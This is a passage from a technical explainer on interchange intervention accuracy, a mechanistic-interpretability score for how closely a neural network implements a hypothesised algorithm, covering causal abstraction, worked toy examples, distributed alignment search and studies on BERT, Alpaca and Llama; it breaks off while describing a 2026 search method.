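# Interchange intervention accuracy: scoring how closely a neural network implements a known algorithm

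## How interchange intervention accuracy is computed

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a neural network's inner workings match an algorithm that a person has written down. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to find out which procedures a trained network carries out. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic in which each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, and passes the result to the next layer. Anyone who has the weights can trace every multiplication, but the trace doesn't show, for example, whether the network adds the first two numbers before it brings in the third. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same observation, that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning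 model, but those facts don't help a human reader understand the principles behind its behaviour.

To test whether a network follows a particular procedure, a researcher writes the procedure as an algorithm and guesses which part of the network holds each of its intermediate results. The researcher then makes the same swap in both, replacing an intermediate result from the computation on one input with the corresponding result from the computation on another. If the guess is right, the network and the algorithm should still produce the same output, even though that output may now be wrong for the input. IIA is the share of swaps after which their outputs match. Atticus Geiger and several co-authors at Stanford introduced the swap in 2020 and the score in 2022, and later authors, including critics, have mostly kept their definitions.

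### Writing an algorithm and a network in the same form

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires describing both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. Variables without parents are inputs, variables that no others depend on are outputs, and the rest are intermediate variables.

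Hierarchical equality, a task psychologists have long used to study relational reasoning, suits this format well. The input is four objects, and the correct output is True when the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. The obvious algorithm checks whether the first two objects are equal, whether the last two are equal, and then whether those two answers agree. Written as a causal model, this algorithm is called the high-level model. It has four input variables, two intermediate variables that can be True or False, and one output. An intermediate quantity in the hypothesised algorithm, such as whether the first two objects are equal, is called a causal variable.

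The format is useful because it allows interventions. Intervening on a variable means switching off its rule and setting its value by hand while every other rule keeps running. Suppose the four objects are a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square. The first two are equal and the last two are not, so the output is False. If we set "are the first two equal?" to False by hand, the last two objects still differ, so the final rule compares False with False and the output becomes True. No input produces both two identical objects and a value of False for that variable, so an intervention can reveal things about a procedure that no list of inputs and outputs contains.

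A network can be described in the same format, with its neurons as the variables. A neuron's value, called its activation, is a real number, and its rule is usually a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations followed by a fixed non-linear function. Intervening on a neuron means overwriting its activation partway through the computation. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand for hierarchical equality. It has eight input neurons (two for each object), three hidden layers of eight neurons, and two output neurons, one for True and one for False. The output neuron with the larger activation gives the answer. The researchers choose the weights so that the first four neurons of the first hidden layer represent whether the first two objects are equal, and the other four represent whether the last two are equal.

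An alignment is a claim that a given part of a network plays the role of a given causal variable. It is true by construction in a handmade network, but in a trained network it is a hypothesis that needs testing.

### One swap, step by step

An interchange intervention sets a value inside a model to one taken from another run of the same model. The input the model is processing is called the base input, and the input to the other run is called the source input.

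*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the operation with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network adds *x* and *y* to get an intermediate sum *S*, then adds *z* to *S*. The alignment places *S* at a location *L* in the network. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the test runs as follows.

1. Run the source through the high-level model and write down the value of *S*, which is 4 + 5 = 9. Run the source through the network too and save the activations at *L*.
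2. Run the base through the high-level model again, but with *S* set to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, where the undisturbed output would have been 6.
3. Run the base through the network, but when the computation reaches *L*, overwrite the activations there with the saved ones. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare. If the network also outputs 12, this pair of inputs counts as a success.

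Wrong answers are informative too. If the network still outputs 6, replacing the activations at *L* made no difference to the sum. If it outputs 15, *L* carried the third number of the source as well as the first two, which is more information than hypothesized. The researcher doesn't need to know which pattern of activations stands for 9, because whatever the network had at *L* while it processed (4, 5, 6) serves as its version of 9.

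This is also why the method copies activations instead of, say, setting them to zero, as other intervention methods do. An activation of zero might not correspond to any value of *S*, and then the high-level model would give no prediction to compare with. A copied activation always has a matching value, because the same source input went through both models.

One success is weak evidence, because the hypothesis predicts agreement for every choice of base and source. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. Only agreement on all of them would show that *L* does in the network what *S* does in the algorithm.

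The test differs from probing, an older technique in which a researcher trains a small model to read some quantity off a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues give the example of an adding network that computes three internal sums: *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z*, and *z* alone. Its output layer puts a weight of 1 on the complete sum and 0 on the other two. A probe can read *x* + *y* perfectly from the first location, even though nothing downstream uses that value. A swap reveals that it is unused, because replacing it with a 9 leaves the output at 6. Across all million pairs of base and source inputs, the network and the algorithm would agree only when *x* + *y* is the same in both, which is true of 6.7% of pairs.

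### The formula

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the pass-or-fail comparison into a percentage. For a single causal variable the score is

$$
\mathrm{IIA} \;=\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|^{2}} \sum_{b,\,s\,\in\,\mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, \mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) \;=\; \kappa\big(\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)\big) \Big]
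$$

and the symbols mean the following.

- $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs, $|\mathcal{X}|$ is how many there are, $b$ is the base input and $s$ the source input. The sum runs over every ordered pair, so (*b*, *s*) and (*s*, *b*) count separately.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model, $V$ is the causal variable under test, and $V(s)$ is the value $V$ takes when $\mathcal{H}$ processes $s$. $\mathcal{H}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$ is then the output of the high-level model on $b$ with $V$ set to that value.
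- $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $L$ is the part of it that the alignment assigns to $V$, and $L(s)$ is the activation there when the network processes $s$. $\mathcal{N}_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ after the swap.
- $\kappa$ translates the network's output into the vocabulary of the algorithm. For a classifier it normally picks the label with the highest probability.
- $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

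If the high-level model has other intermediate variables, the researchers first substitute them into the remaining rules so that the formula concerns only $V$.

Most interesting algorithms have more than one causal variable, and a network might pass the test for each of them separately and fail when two change at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore give a version for $k$ variables $V_1, \dots, V_k$, each with its own source input and its own part of the network, where the parts may not overlap:

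$$
\mathrm{IIA} \;=\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|^{k+1}} \sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k\,\in\,\mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, \mathcal{H}_{V_1 \leftarrow V_1(s_1),\,\dots,\,V_k \leftarrow V_k(s_k)}(b) \;=\; \kappa\big(\mathcal{N}_{L_1 \leftarrow L_1(s_1),\,\dots,\,L_k \leftarrow L_k(s_k)}(b)\big) \Big]
$$

The exponent is $k+1$ because each term now involves one base and $k$ sources, so the number of combinations grows quickly with $k$. Hierarchical equality over only three shapes has 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 base–source pairs for a swap of one equality variable and 531,441 combinations for a swap of both. Language models have too many possible inputs to enumerate, so in practice the score is an average over a random sample. The sample often mixes single and double swaps. In the 2023 experiments on the high-level model with both equality relations, some interventions swapped one variable from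 one source and others swapped both from two sources.

Geiger and colleagues define IIA more generally still, as an expected value over a probability distribution on swaps. Someone therefore has to choose which swaps to include and how heavily to weight them, and this choice can change the score considerably. If the distribution includes only swaps in which base and source are the same input, the swaps change nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

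A score of 1 over all pairs means that the high-level model is an exact causal abstraction of the network with respect to the variables tested. Lower scores fall under approximate causal abstraction, in which the same relation holds to a degree.

### A network that is right on every input and scores 81.25%

The 2022 paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. The task is Boolean conjunction: two inputs, *p* and *q*, each True or False, and an output that is True only if both are. The high-level model has two causal variables that simply copy the inputs, $V_1 = p$ and $V_2 = q$, and its output is "$V_1$ and $V_2$". The network encodes True as 1 and False as 0, and it has two hidden neurons:

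$$
H_1 = 0.45\,p + 0.05\,q, \qquad H_2 = 0.05\,p + 0.5\,q .
$$

It outputs True if $H_1 + H_2 - 1$ is greater than zero. The alignment pairs $V_1$ with $H_1$ and $V_2$ with $H_2$.

| Input (*p*, *q*) | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_1 + H_2 - 1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
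| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

Every output is correct, so ordinary accuracy is 100%. Four inputs make 16 ordered base–source pairs, and swapping each of the two variables gives 32 swaps. The high-level model outputs False on 24 of these, and so does the network, because $H_1 + H_2$ never exceeds 0.60 on them. The high-level model outputs True on the other eight.

| Swapped neuron | Base | Source | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_1 + H_2 - 1$ | Network | Match |
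|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1$ | T, T | T, T | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True | yes |
| $H_1$ | T, T | T, F | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | False | no |
| $H_1$ | F, T | T, T | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | False | no |
| $H_1$ | F, T | T, F | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | False | no |
| $H_2$ | T, T | T, T | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True | yes |
| $H_2$ | T, T | F, T | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | False | no |
| $H_2$ | T, F | T, T | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | False | no |
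| $H_2$ | T, F | F, T | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | False | no |

The network's output disagrees with the algorithm's in six of the 32 interventions, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. Each variable alone gives the same accuracy, 13/16. Four of the six failures land exactly on the threshold and count as False, so a tiny change in one weight would change the score.

The failures come from two small leaks in the network's weights. In the high-level model, $V_1$ depends on *p* alone. In the network, $H_1$ depends on *p* but also picks up 0.05 from *q*, while $H_2$ picks up 0.05 from *p*. Without these leaks, the activations for (True, True) would be 0.45 and 0.50, which add up to 0.95 and miss the threshold. So the network gets the one True case right only because each neuron also responds to the input that the high-level model assigns to the other neuron. A swap that takes $H_1$ from the source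 (True, False) removes one leak, and a swap that combines (True, False) with (False, True) removes both.

Geiger and colleagues then change the network slightly, with a single update of a training method that penalises it when its output after a swap differs from the algorithm's. The weight from *p* to $H_1$ rises from 0.45 to 0.5012, the weight from *q* to $H_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.5512, the bias goes from −1 to −0.9488, and the two output weights end up a little over 1. The direct contributions now exceed the threshold without the leaks, so all 32 swaps agree and IIA is 100%. The old and new networks give identical outputs on all four inputs, so neither ordinary accuracy nor any other test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

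For this toy network, the difference seems not to matter if one cares only about outputs. None of its four possible inputs produces the hidden state (0.45, 0.50), and the paper acknowledges the same about the swap it illustrates. The reason to care about more than outputs comes from networks whose inputs nobody can list. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the method makes the usual argument that a model that reaches correct answers by departing from the intended procedure may go wrong on inputs unlike those in the test set, and that IIA can flag the departure beforehand. Strictly, a low score shows only that the network does not follow this algorithm under this alignment. It might follow another algorithm, or the same one in a different place.

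### Three kinds of alignment map

In the Boolean example each causal variable had a neuron to itself. Trained networks seldom oblige, and a single neuron often contributes to several quantities at once. The 2023 paper has a second network for Boolean conjunction that makes the difficulty concrete. Its hidden neurons are

$$
H_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad H_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ ,
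$$

and it outputs True if $H_1 + H_2 > 1.8$. Again it is right on all four inputs. Take (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source, and swap $H_1$ on the assumption that it holds *p*. The high-level model now has two Trues and outputs True. In the network, $H_1$ becomes 0.60 and $H_2$ stays at 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the output is False. If one works through all 32 single swaps, two fail, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment scores 93.75%.

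The alignment is at fault. The weights only rotate the input vector (*p*, *q*) by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden activations back by 20 degrees gives exactly *p* as the first coordinate and *q* as the second. Every swap succeeds in these rotated coordinates. For example, if the experimenter swaps the first coordinate and then rotates forward again before the network continues, the hidden neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network correctly outputs True.

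A function that re-expresses a layer's activations in this way, so that a causal variable gets coordinates of its own, is an alignment map. Write $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the layer's activations on base and source, $\phi$ for the alignment map, and $m$ for a list of ones and zeros, with ones at the coordinates assigned to the variable. The layer after the swap is

$$
h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\, m \odot \phi(h_s) + (1-m) \odot \phi(h_b) \,\big),
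$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The map has to be invertible because the rest of the network expects activations in their original form. Invertibility also guarantees that when base and source are the same input the operation changes nothing.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) sort the maps in use by how flexible they are and link each kind to a view of how networks store information.

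The most restricted map leaves the activations unchanged, $\phi(h) = h$, so a causal variable has to occupy a set of whole neurons. This fits the view that neurons are the natural units of a network. Finding the variable then means searching over subsets of neurons. Sutter and colleagues add neurons one at a time, each time taking the one that lowers the error most. Geiger and colleagues slide a window of fixed width along the layer. Neither search is exhaustive. The 2023 paper estimates that an exhaustive search over subsets of 32 of the 768 neurons in a layer of the language model BERT would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds.

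A rotation multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, $\phi(h) = Rh$, which preserves lengths and angles and which its own transpose undoes. This goes with the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks store information along directions in the space of activations, whether or not those directions coincide with neurons. For a rotation the swap simplifies to

$$
h' = h_b + P\,(h_s - h_b), \qquad P = R^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\,R .
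$$

$P$ projects onto the subspace that the alignment assigns to the variable. The swap replaces the base activation's component in that subspace with the source activation's and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. Swapping whole neurons is a special case, because renumbering neurons is an orthogonal map. The best rotation therefore scores at least as high as the best set of neurons of the same size on the same pairs.

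Non-linear invertible functions can bend the space as well as rotate it. Sutter and colleagues use a reversible residual network, a small neural network in which each layer adds a learned function of one half of the coordinates to the other half, so subtracting the same amount undoes the layer exactly. They make the map more or less powerful by changing its depth and width. In their experiments on hierarchical equality, the main version has ten layers of width 16, while the network under study has three layers of width 16. The alignment map can thus be larger than the network it describes, and the later disagreement over IIA is largely about whether that is acceptable.

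### Distributed alignment search

For rotations and anything more flexible, the candidates form a continuum, so they can't all be tried one by one. The 2023 paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks.

1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights. Choose a layer, a high-level model, and how many rotated coordinates each causal variable gets. These choices stay fixed for the whole run.
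2. Draw a base input and a source input (or one source for each variable under test). Run the interchange intervention in the high-level model and keep its output as the target label.
3. Run the network on base and source up to the chosen layer, and multiply both lists of activations by the current matrix $R$.
4. In the rotated base activations, overwrite the coordinates that belong to the variable with those from the source.
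5. Multiply by $R^{\top}$ to return to the original neurons, and run the rest of the network.
6. Compute the loss, which is the cross-entropy between the network's output probabilities and the target label. It is small when the network gives the algorithm's answer a high probability.
7. Pass the gradient of the loss back through the frozen network, and update $R$ alone, in a way that keeps it orthogonal. Go back to step 2.
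8. When training ends, fix $R$, draw base–source pairs that played no part in training, and count how often the network's top answer after the swap equals the high-level model's. The proportion is the IIA.

Training uses cross-entropy loss instead of IIA because cross-entropy changes smoothly with $R$. IIA is a count, and a small change to $R$ usually leaves every top answer the same, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

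The labels in step 2 come from the high-level model, so DAS looks for the rotation under which the hypothesis fits the network best, and the IIA it returns is the best score the search could find. The held-out pairs in step 8 guard against a rotation that fits only the training pairs. For hierarchical equality, the 2023 experiments used 640,000 training pairs and set aside 19,200 for testing, but the main tables in that paper report IIA on the training data, while Sutter and colleagues score on a held-out set. Gradient descent can get stuck, so Geiger and colleagues ran each search three times from different random starting points and reported the best run. Sutter and colleagues report the best of ten runs, along with the mean and a confidence interval.

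The 2023 paper reports that finding a rotation took 502 seconds for hierarchical equality and 1,105 seconds for the BERT experiment. It notes that the method would work with any invertible map that gradient descent can optimize, but uses only rotations because other maps are harder to implement efficiently.

The size of the subspace in step 1 is hard to choose. In a hierarchical-equality network with 16 neurons per layer, the high-level model with both equality variables scored 0.88 at the first layer with one coordinate per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. Eight is the maximum because two variables with eight coordinates each fill the layer, so swapping both at once replaces everything the layer held about the base input. A researcher who sets the size too low misses some of the structure, but trying every size for a layer with 1,024 dimensions would take 1,024 runs.

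Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid this problem with boundless DAS, which uses gradient descent to learn the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Each causal variable has a boundary, an adjustable number that marks where its block of rotated coordinates ends. During training, coordinates near the boundary take a blend of the base and source values, which allows gradient descent to adjust the boundary. A temperature setting falls as training proceeds, making the boundary sharper. Before computing IIA, Wu and colleagues set every coordinate to either fully swapped or untouched, so the final score comes from the same hard swaps as in ordinary DAS.

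## The case for reading the score as partial credit

In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues say that a network trained on a complex real-world task is unlikely to match a hand-written algorithm on every swap. If a hypothesis about a network could only pass or fail, nearly all hypotheses would fail, and one that predicts 95% of swaps would get the same verdict as one that does no better than guessing. Geiger and colleagues therefore want a relation between network and algorithm that can hold to a degree. They think IIA measures that relation because it compares what the network and the algorithm do after a researcher has changed a value inside both.

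They also think neural networks are the right place to insist on such a test. People who study weather, brains or economies also want simple models of complicated systems, but they can't set the parts of those systems at will. In a network, a researcher can read every activation exactly and overwrite any of them. Geiger and colleagues conclude in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers should test claims about a network's structure with experiments strict enough to refute them.

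### Two routes to the same state

The exact relation comes from the theory of causal models, where researchers wanted to know when two models at different levels of detail describe the same system. It needs two translations. The first, τ, turns a complete state of the network (the value of every neuron) into a complete state of the algorithm. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

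Take some intervention *I* on the network. A researcher can carry it out, let the network run, and translate the final state with τ. Or the researcher can translate the intervention with ω, carry it out in the algorithm, and let the algorithm run. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if both routes end in the same state,

$$
\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{N}_{I})\big) \;=\; \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}\big),
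$$

for every intervention that ω covers. Here Solve means the values of all the variables once the model has run. Mathematicians draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say that the diagram commutes.

Constructive abstraction is a stricter version in which each high-level variable has its own cluster of neurons, the clusters don't overlap, and τ maps each cluster to its variable separately. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such alignment breaks down into three steps: ignore some neurons, merge each remaining cluster into one variable, and merge each variable's equivalent values. In the handmade network for hierarchical equality, the last two steps turn the first four neurons into one variable and their activation patterns into True and False.

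The third step is the easiest to get wrong, and an example from the same paper shows how. A small network outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons,

$$
y_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0), \qquad y_2 = \max(x_2 - x_1,\, 0), \qquad y_3 = x_1 + x_2 ,
$$

and its output is half their sum. For 5 and 3 the neurons are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues ignore $y_3$, merge $y_1$ and $y_2$, and then merge values until all that remains is the answer to "is $x_1$ at least $x_2$?". This leaves a simple algorithm, which compares the two numbers and returns the winner. They present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but a single swap breaks it. Let the base be (5, 3) and the source (9, 1). The first number is larger in both, so the algorithm predicts that the swap changes nothing and the answer stays 5. In the network, the swap sets $y_1$ to 8 and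 leaves $y_2$ at 0, so the output is (8 + 0 + 8)/2 = 8. The output neuron uses the size of the gap between the numbers, and the merge threw that size away.

If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the network and the algorithm agree on every ordinary input. After a swap, they agree only when the two numbers differ by the same amount in the base as in the source, which is true of 6.7% of base-source pairs. So even a network small enough to write on one line can easily fail to implement an algorithm exactly.

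### Average error and worst-case error

In *Approximate Causal Abstractions* (2019), Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern loosened the exact relation, which requires both routes to end in the same state. They measure the distance between the two end states and take the largest distance over all interventions, called α. A smaller α means a better approximation.

Geiger and colleagues leave more open. Their approximate transformation has three parts that the researcher picks: a function Sim that compares the two end states, a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over interventions, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$ that boils all the comparisons down to one number:

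$$
\mathbb{S}_{I \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\, \mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{N}_{I})),\; \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)})\big) \Big].
$$

They illustrate it with a model that adds whole numbers and an algorithm that adds only multiples of ten. Comparing the two requires rounding the model's inputs and output down to the nearest ten. For 12 + 25, the model's sum of 37 rounds to 30, which matches the algorithm's 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 + 25, the model's sum of 42 rounds to 40, but the algorithm still gets 30. The algorithm is 10 too low whenever the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

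The same comparison gets different scores under different statistics. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern would record the largest error, 10, while someone who only counts matches would record 55%. The choice of statistic can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second algorithm gives the right sum after 99 interventions in 100 and misses by 100 on the other one. It would rank above the first algorithm by matches, with 99% against 55%, but below it by largest error, with 100 against 10.

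| Algorithm | Share of matches | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds multiples of ten | 55% | 4.5 | 10 |
| Right 99 times in 100, otherwise off by 100 | 99% | 1 | 100 |

The second algorithm wins on matches and on average error, and loses badly on largest error.

IIA corresponds to the match column. The formula above becomes the formula for IIA when Sim is 1 if the network and the algorithm give the same output and 0 otherwise, the statistic is the average, and the distribution covers interchange interventions. The DAS paper calls this α-on-average approximate abstraction and notes that it "coincides with IIA", so a network with an IIA of 0.9 stands in the relation to degree 0.9. A high α is good here, whereas in the 2019 definition α is an error and a low one is good. The equivalence gives the score a place in a general theory, but because it holds by definition, it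 isn't independent evidence that the score picks out networks that really follow the algorithm. IIA also compares only outputs, whereas the exact relation compares every variable in the two end states.

Averaging makes sense when each comparison is either a match or a miss. A single failed swap would make a worst-case score 0, so that score would be equivalent to the pass-or-fail test. An average still distinguishes a nearly right hypothesis from a bad one.

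IIA is an average, so it doesn't show which swaps fail. The three-digit adder has a million base–source pairs, and an IIA of 99.9% leaves 1,000 failures. Those could be all 1,000 swaps into the base input (9, 9, 9), or one swap into each of 1,000 different bases, and the score would be the same. Geiger and colleagues accept that some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful explanation for safety reasons while others matter less, so they let the researcher choose the distribution and the statistic to fit the purpose. That seems right, but it requires someone to know in advance which inputs are dangerous. Later authors have tried sorting inputs by whether their swaps succeed.

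The template also makes older methods comparable with IIA. LIME explains one prediction of a complicated model by fitting a simple model that gives similar outputs on nearby inputs. It measures fidelity as the average distance between the two models' outputs. Geiger and colleagues show that this is also an approximate transformation, with a distribution that includes only changes to the input. LIME therefore gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, even if they work differently inside. It could not distinguish the two Boolean networks in the previous section, which have IIAs of 81.25% and 100%. Geiger and colleagues give weight to internal swaps to detect such differences.

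### Only values that the network produces

Interchange interventions cannot establish full constructive abstraction, which covers every setting of a cluster of neurons that has a meaning in the algorithm, including settings that no input causes. An interchange intervention copies its values from a real run, so it can test only a small part of these settings. In the handmade hierarchical-equality network, the four neurons for the left pair depend only on the first two objects. With three shapes there are nine such pairs, so the neurons take at most nine of the infinitely many settings possible for four real-valued neurons.

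Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define the weaker relation and call it interchange abstraction. Each high-level variable has a cluster of neurons, and the clusters don't overlap. An interchange intervention takes any number of separate groups of intermediate variables and a source input for each group. It sets each group to the values that group takes on its source, in both the network and the algorithm, and then runs both on the same base input. Interchange abstraction holds if the outputs agree, after translation, for every choice of groups, sources and base. Lorenz and Tull show that this is the same as constructive abstraction with the intervened values restricted to those that the network's own inputs produce. They define it because the relation often can't be checked on arbitrary values.

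The adder can score 100% and still differ from the algorithm on activations that no input produces. Suppose one neuron holds the sum of the first two digits, and the later layers add the third digit correctly when that neuron is between 0 and 18 but return 0 when it is larger. No input takes the neuron above 18, so all million swaps succeed and IIA is 100%. But if someone sets the neuron to 25 by hand, the network returns 0, while an algorithm that can add 25 returns 25 plus the third digit. Interchange abstraction therefore holds, but constructive abstraction fails if τ treats an activation of 25 as the number 25. Geiger and colleagues avoid this conflict by leaving the translation undefined for activations that no input produces, while Beckers and Halpern's earlier definition required a translation for every setting.

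For most purposes, researchers should probably want the weaker relation, because a network that will only run on real inputs has no obvious need to handle an activation of 25 sensibly. But the restriction applies to each cluster separately, so a swap that combines one cluster from the source with the rest from the base can still put the layer in a state that no input produces, as the Boolean example showed.

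Lorenz and Tull also define a relation that the work on DAS had left implicit, which they call iso-interchange abstraction. It holds when an algorithm is an interchange abstraction of the network after the network is re-expressed through an invertible function. The function can be a rotation or any other that respects the network's causal structure. The relation is exact, and the IIA from a DAS run measures the degree to which it holds.

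### The record from 2021 to 2023

The early applications were on small networks and on language models that newer ones have long since replaced, but their results made people take the method seriously.

The first large example of partial credit came before the score existed. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their dataset pairs sentences full of quantifiers, such as "every" and "some", and a tree-shaped algorithm from formal logic generates the correct labels. They compared a network based on BERT, a language model from 2018, with a simpler baseline. Using swaps, they found that the BERT network carried out parts of the tree, but they found no such structure in the baseline. Partial credit here meant that only some of the algorithm's variables had a counterpart in the network.

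The hierarchical equality study in the DAS paper is the clearest case for a graded score, because Geiger and colleagues tested three rival algorithms that all solve the task on a network that solves it perfectly. The network has three hidden layers and receives each object as a random vector. The first algorithm computes both the left and right equality relations. The second computes only the left one and leaves the rest to the final step. The third only stores which object came first. The IIAs below are for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight rotated coordinates per variable, followed by the first algorithm's scores when each variable had to occupy whole neurons.

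| High-level model and alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations, learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only, learned rotation | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of first object, learned rotation | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both equality relations, best whole neurons found by search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Both equality relations, whole neurons closest to the rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

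The output is True or False, so guessing would score about 0.50. Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the eight coordinates that held left equality actually stored the two objects, to be compared later. They trained a second rotation within that subspace to find the identity of the first object, and it scored 0.51. So the network had kept whether the objects were equal, but not the objects themselves.

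They ran the same analysis on a version of BERT trained to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and a negation reverses the relation. The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentence contains a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS found a perfect alignment (IIA 1.00) at the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, with 256 rotated coordinates per variable. IIA was 0.67 at layer 7 and 0.86 at layer 11. Unlike the subspace in the equality task, the entailment subspace split almost perfectly (0.98) into one part for each word, so BERT seems to have stored the two words there rather than whether one entails the other. The IIA of 1.00 was compatible with both readings. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first word also reached 0.96 at this layer, whereas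 the one that stores only the first object never rose above 0.55 in the equality task.

The scores for a brute-force search over whole neurons in that experiment deserve little weight. They are the same nine numbers as in the hierarchical equality experiment, although the networks, layers and tasks differ, so they look like a copying error. The paper separately reports scores near 0.50 for the whole-neuron alignments closest to the learned rotations.

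Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which got half of the equality problems right. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, though it could in networks with hidden layers orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took the result as a check that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. But the gains in very wide networks suggest that it can, since nothing in those networks computes equality and the score still rose when DAS had more room to search.

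Wu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it a price and a range, and told it to say yes only if the price fell inside the range. They tested four algorithms. One checks the lower limit, another checks both limits, a third measures how far the price is from the middle of the range, and the last stores the range. The two algorithms that check limits fitted much better than the other two, and the alignment held up when the researchers changed the inputs and the wording of the instructions. Nobody had designed Alpaca to check limits, and the study made it plausible that researchers could test algorithms on general-purpose language models, not only on toy models.

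### Uses in 2026

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answers questions like "what month is six months after August?". The paper found that the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 as ordinary numbers, and later layers turn 14 into February. Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, so it was natural to guess that the model would instead move six steps around the circle of twelve.

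They used DAS to find where the model holds three variables at the last word of the question: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They also ran it on weekdays, hours of the day, and plain sums of numbers up to 100, with a separate search for each task. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18 (the part of the layer that transforms each word's activations separately), swaps of either input succeed more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points, and the IIA for the answer reaches 100%. So the model combines the two inputs in that block. The same thing happens at layer 18 in all four tasks.

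These scores alone can't distinguish addition from movement around a circle, because both procedures start from the same inputs and end with the same month. Only addition produces 14 on the way to February. Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped activations between tasks. If the model adds, copying the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make it answer February. This worked at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks, and for months it came close to the model's normal accuracy. A random guess among twelve months would be right about 8% of the time. Copying from a month question into a sum made the model output the expected total over 60% of the time, if 114 counts as a success along with 14, and never made it output a month. Even for questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", swaps revealed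 the correct total (here 30) 63% of the time.

None of those transfer rates is close to 100%, and the study is more convincing because it treats them as partial evidence instead of setting a pass mark. But its conclusion also rests on two other findings. The researchers found no circle at the last word until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. They also traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that block, and found that all four tasks reuse them.

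Researchers have also tried to speed up the search for locations with high IIA. DAS has to train a new rotation for every candidate location, which is slow when there are many layers and word positions to try. The four-step method in *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) looks for promising locations first and trains rotations afterwards, or not at all.

1. For a set of base–source pairs, swap each high-level variable in the algorithm and record how the output changes. Do the same for each candidate location in the network.
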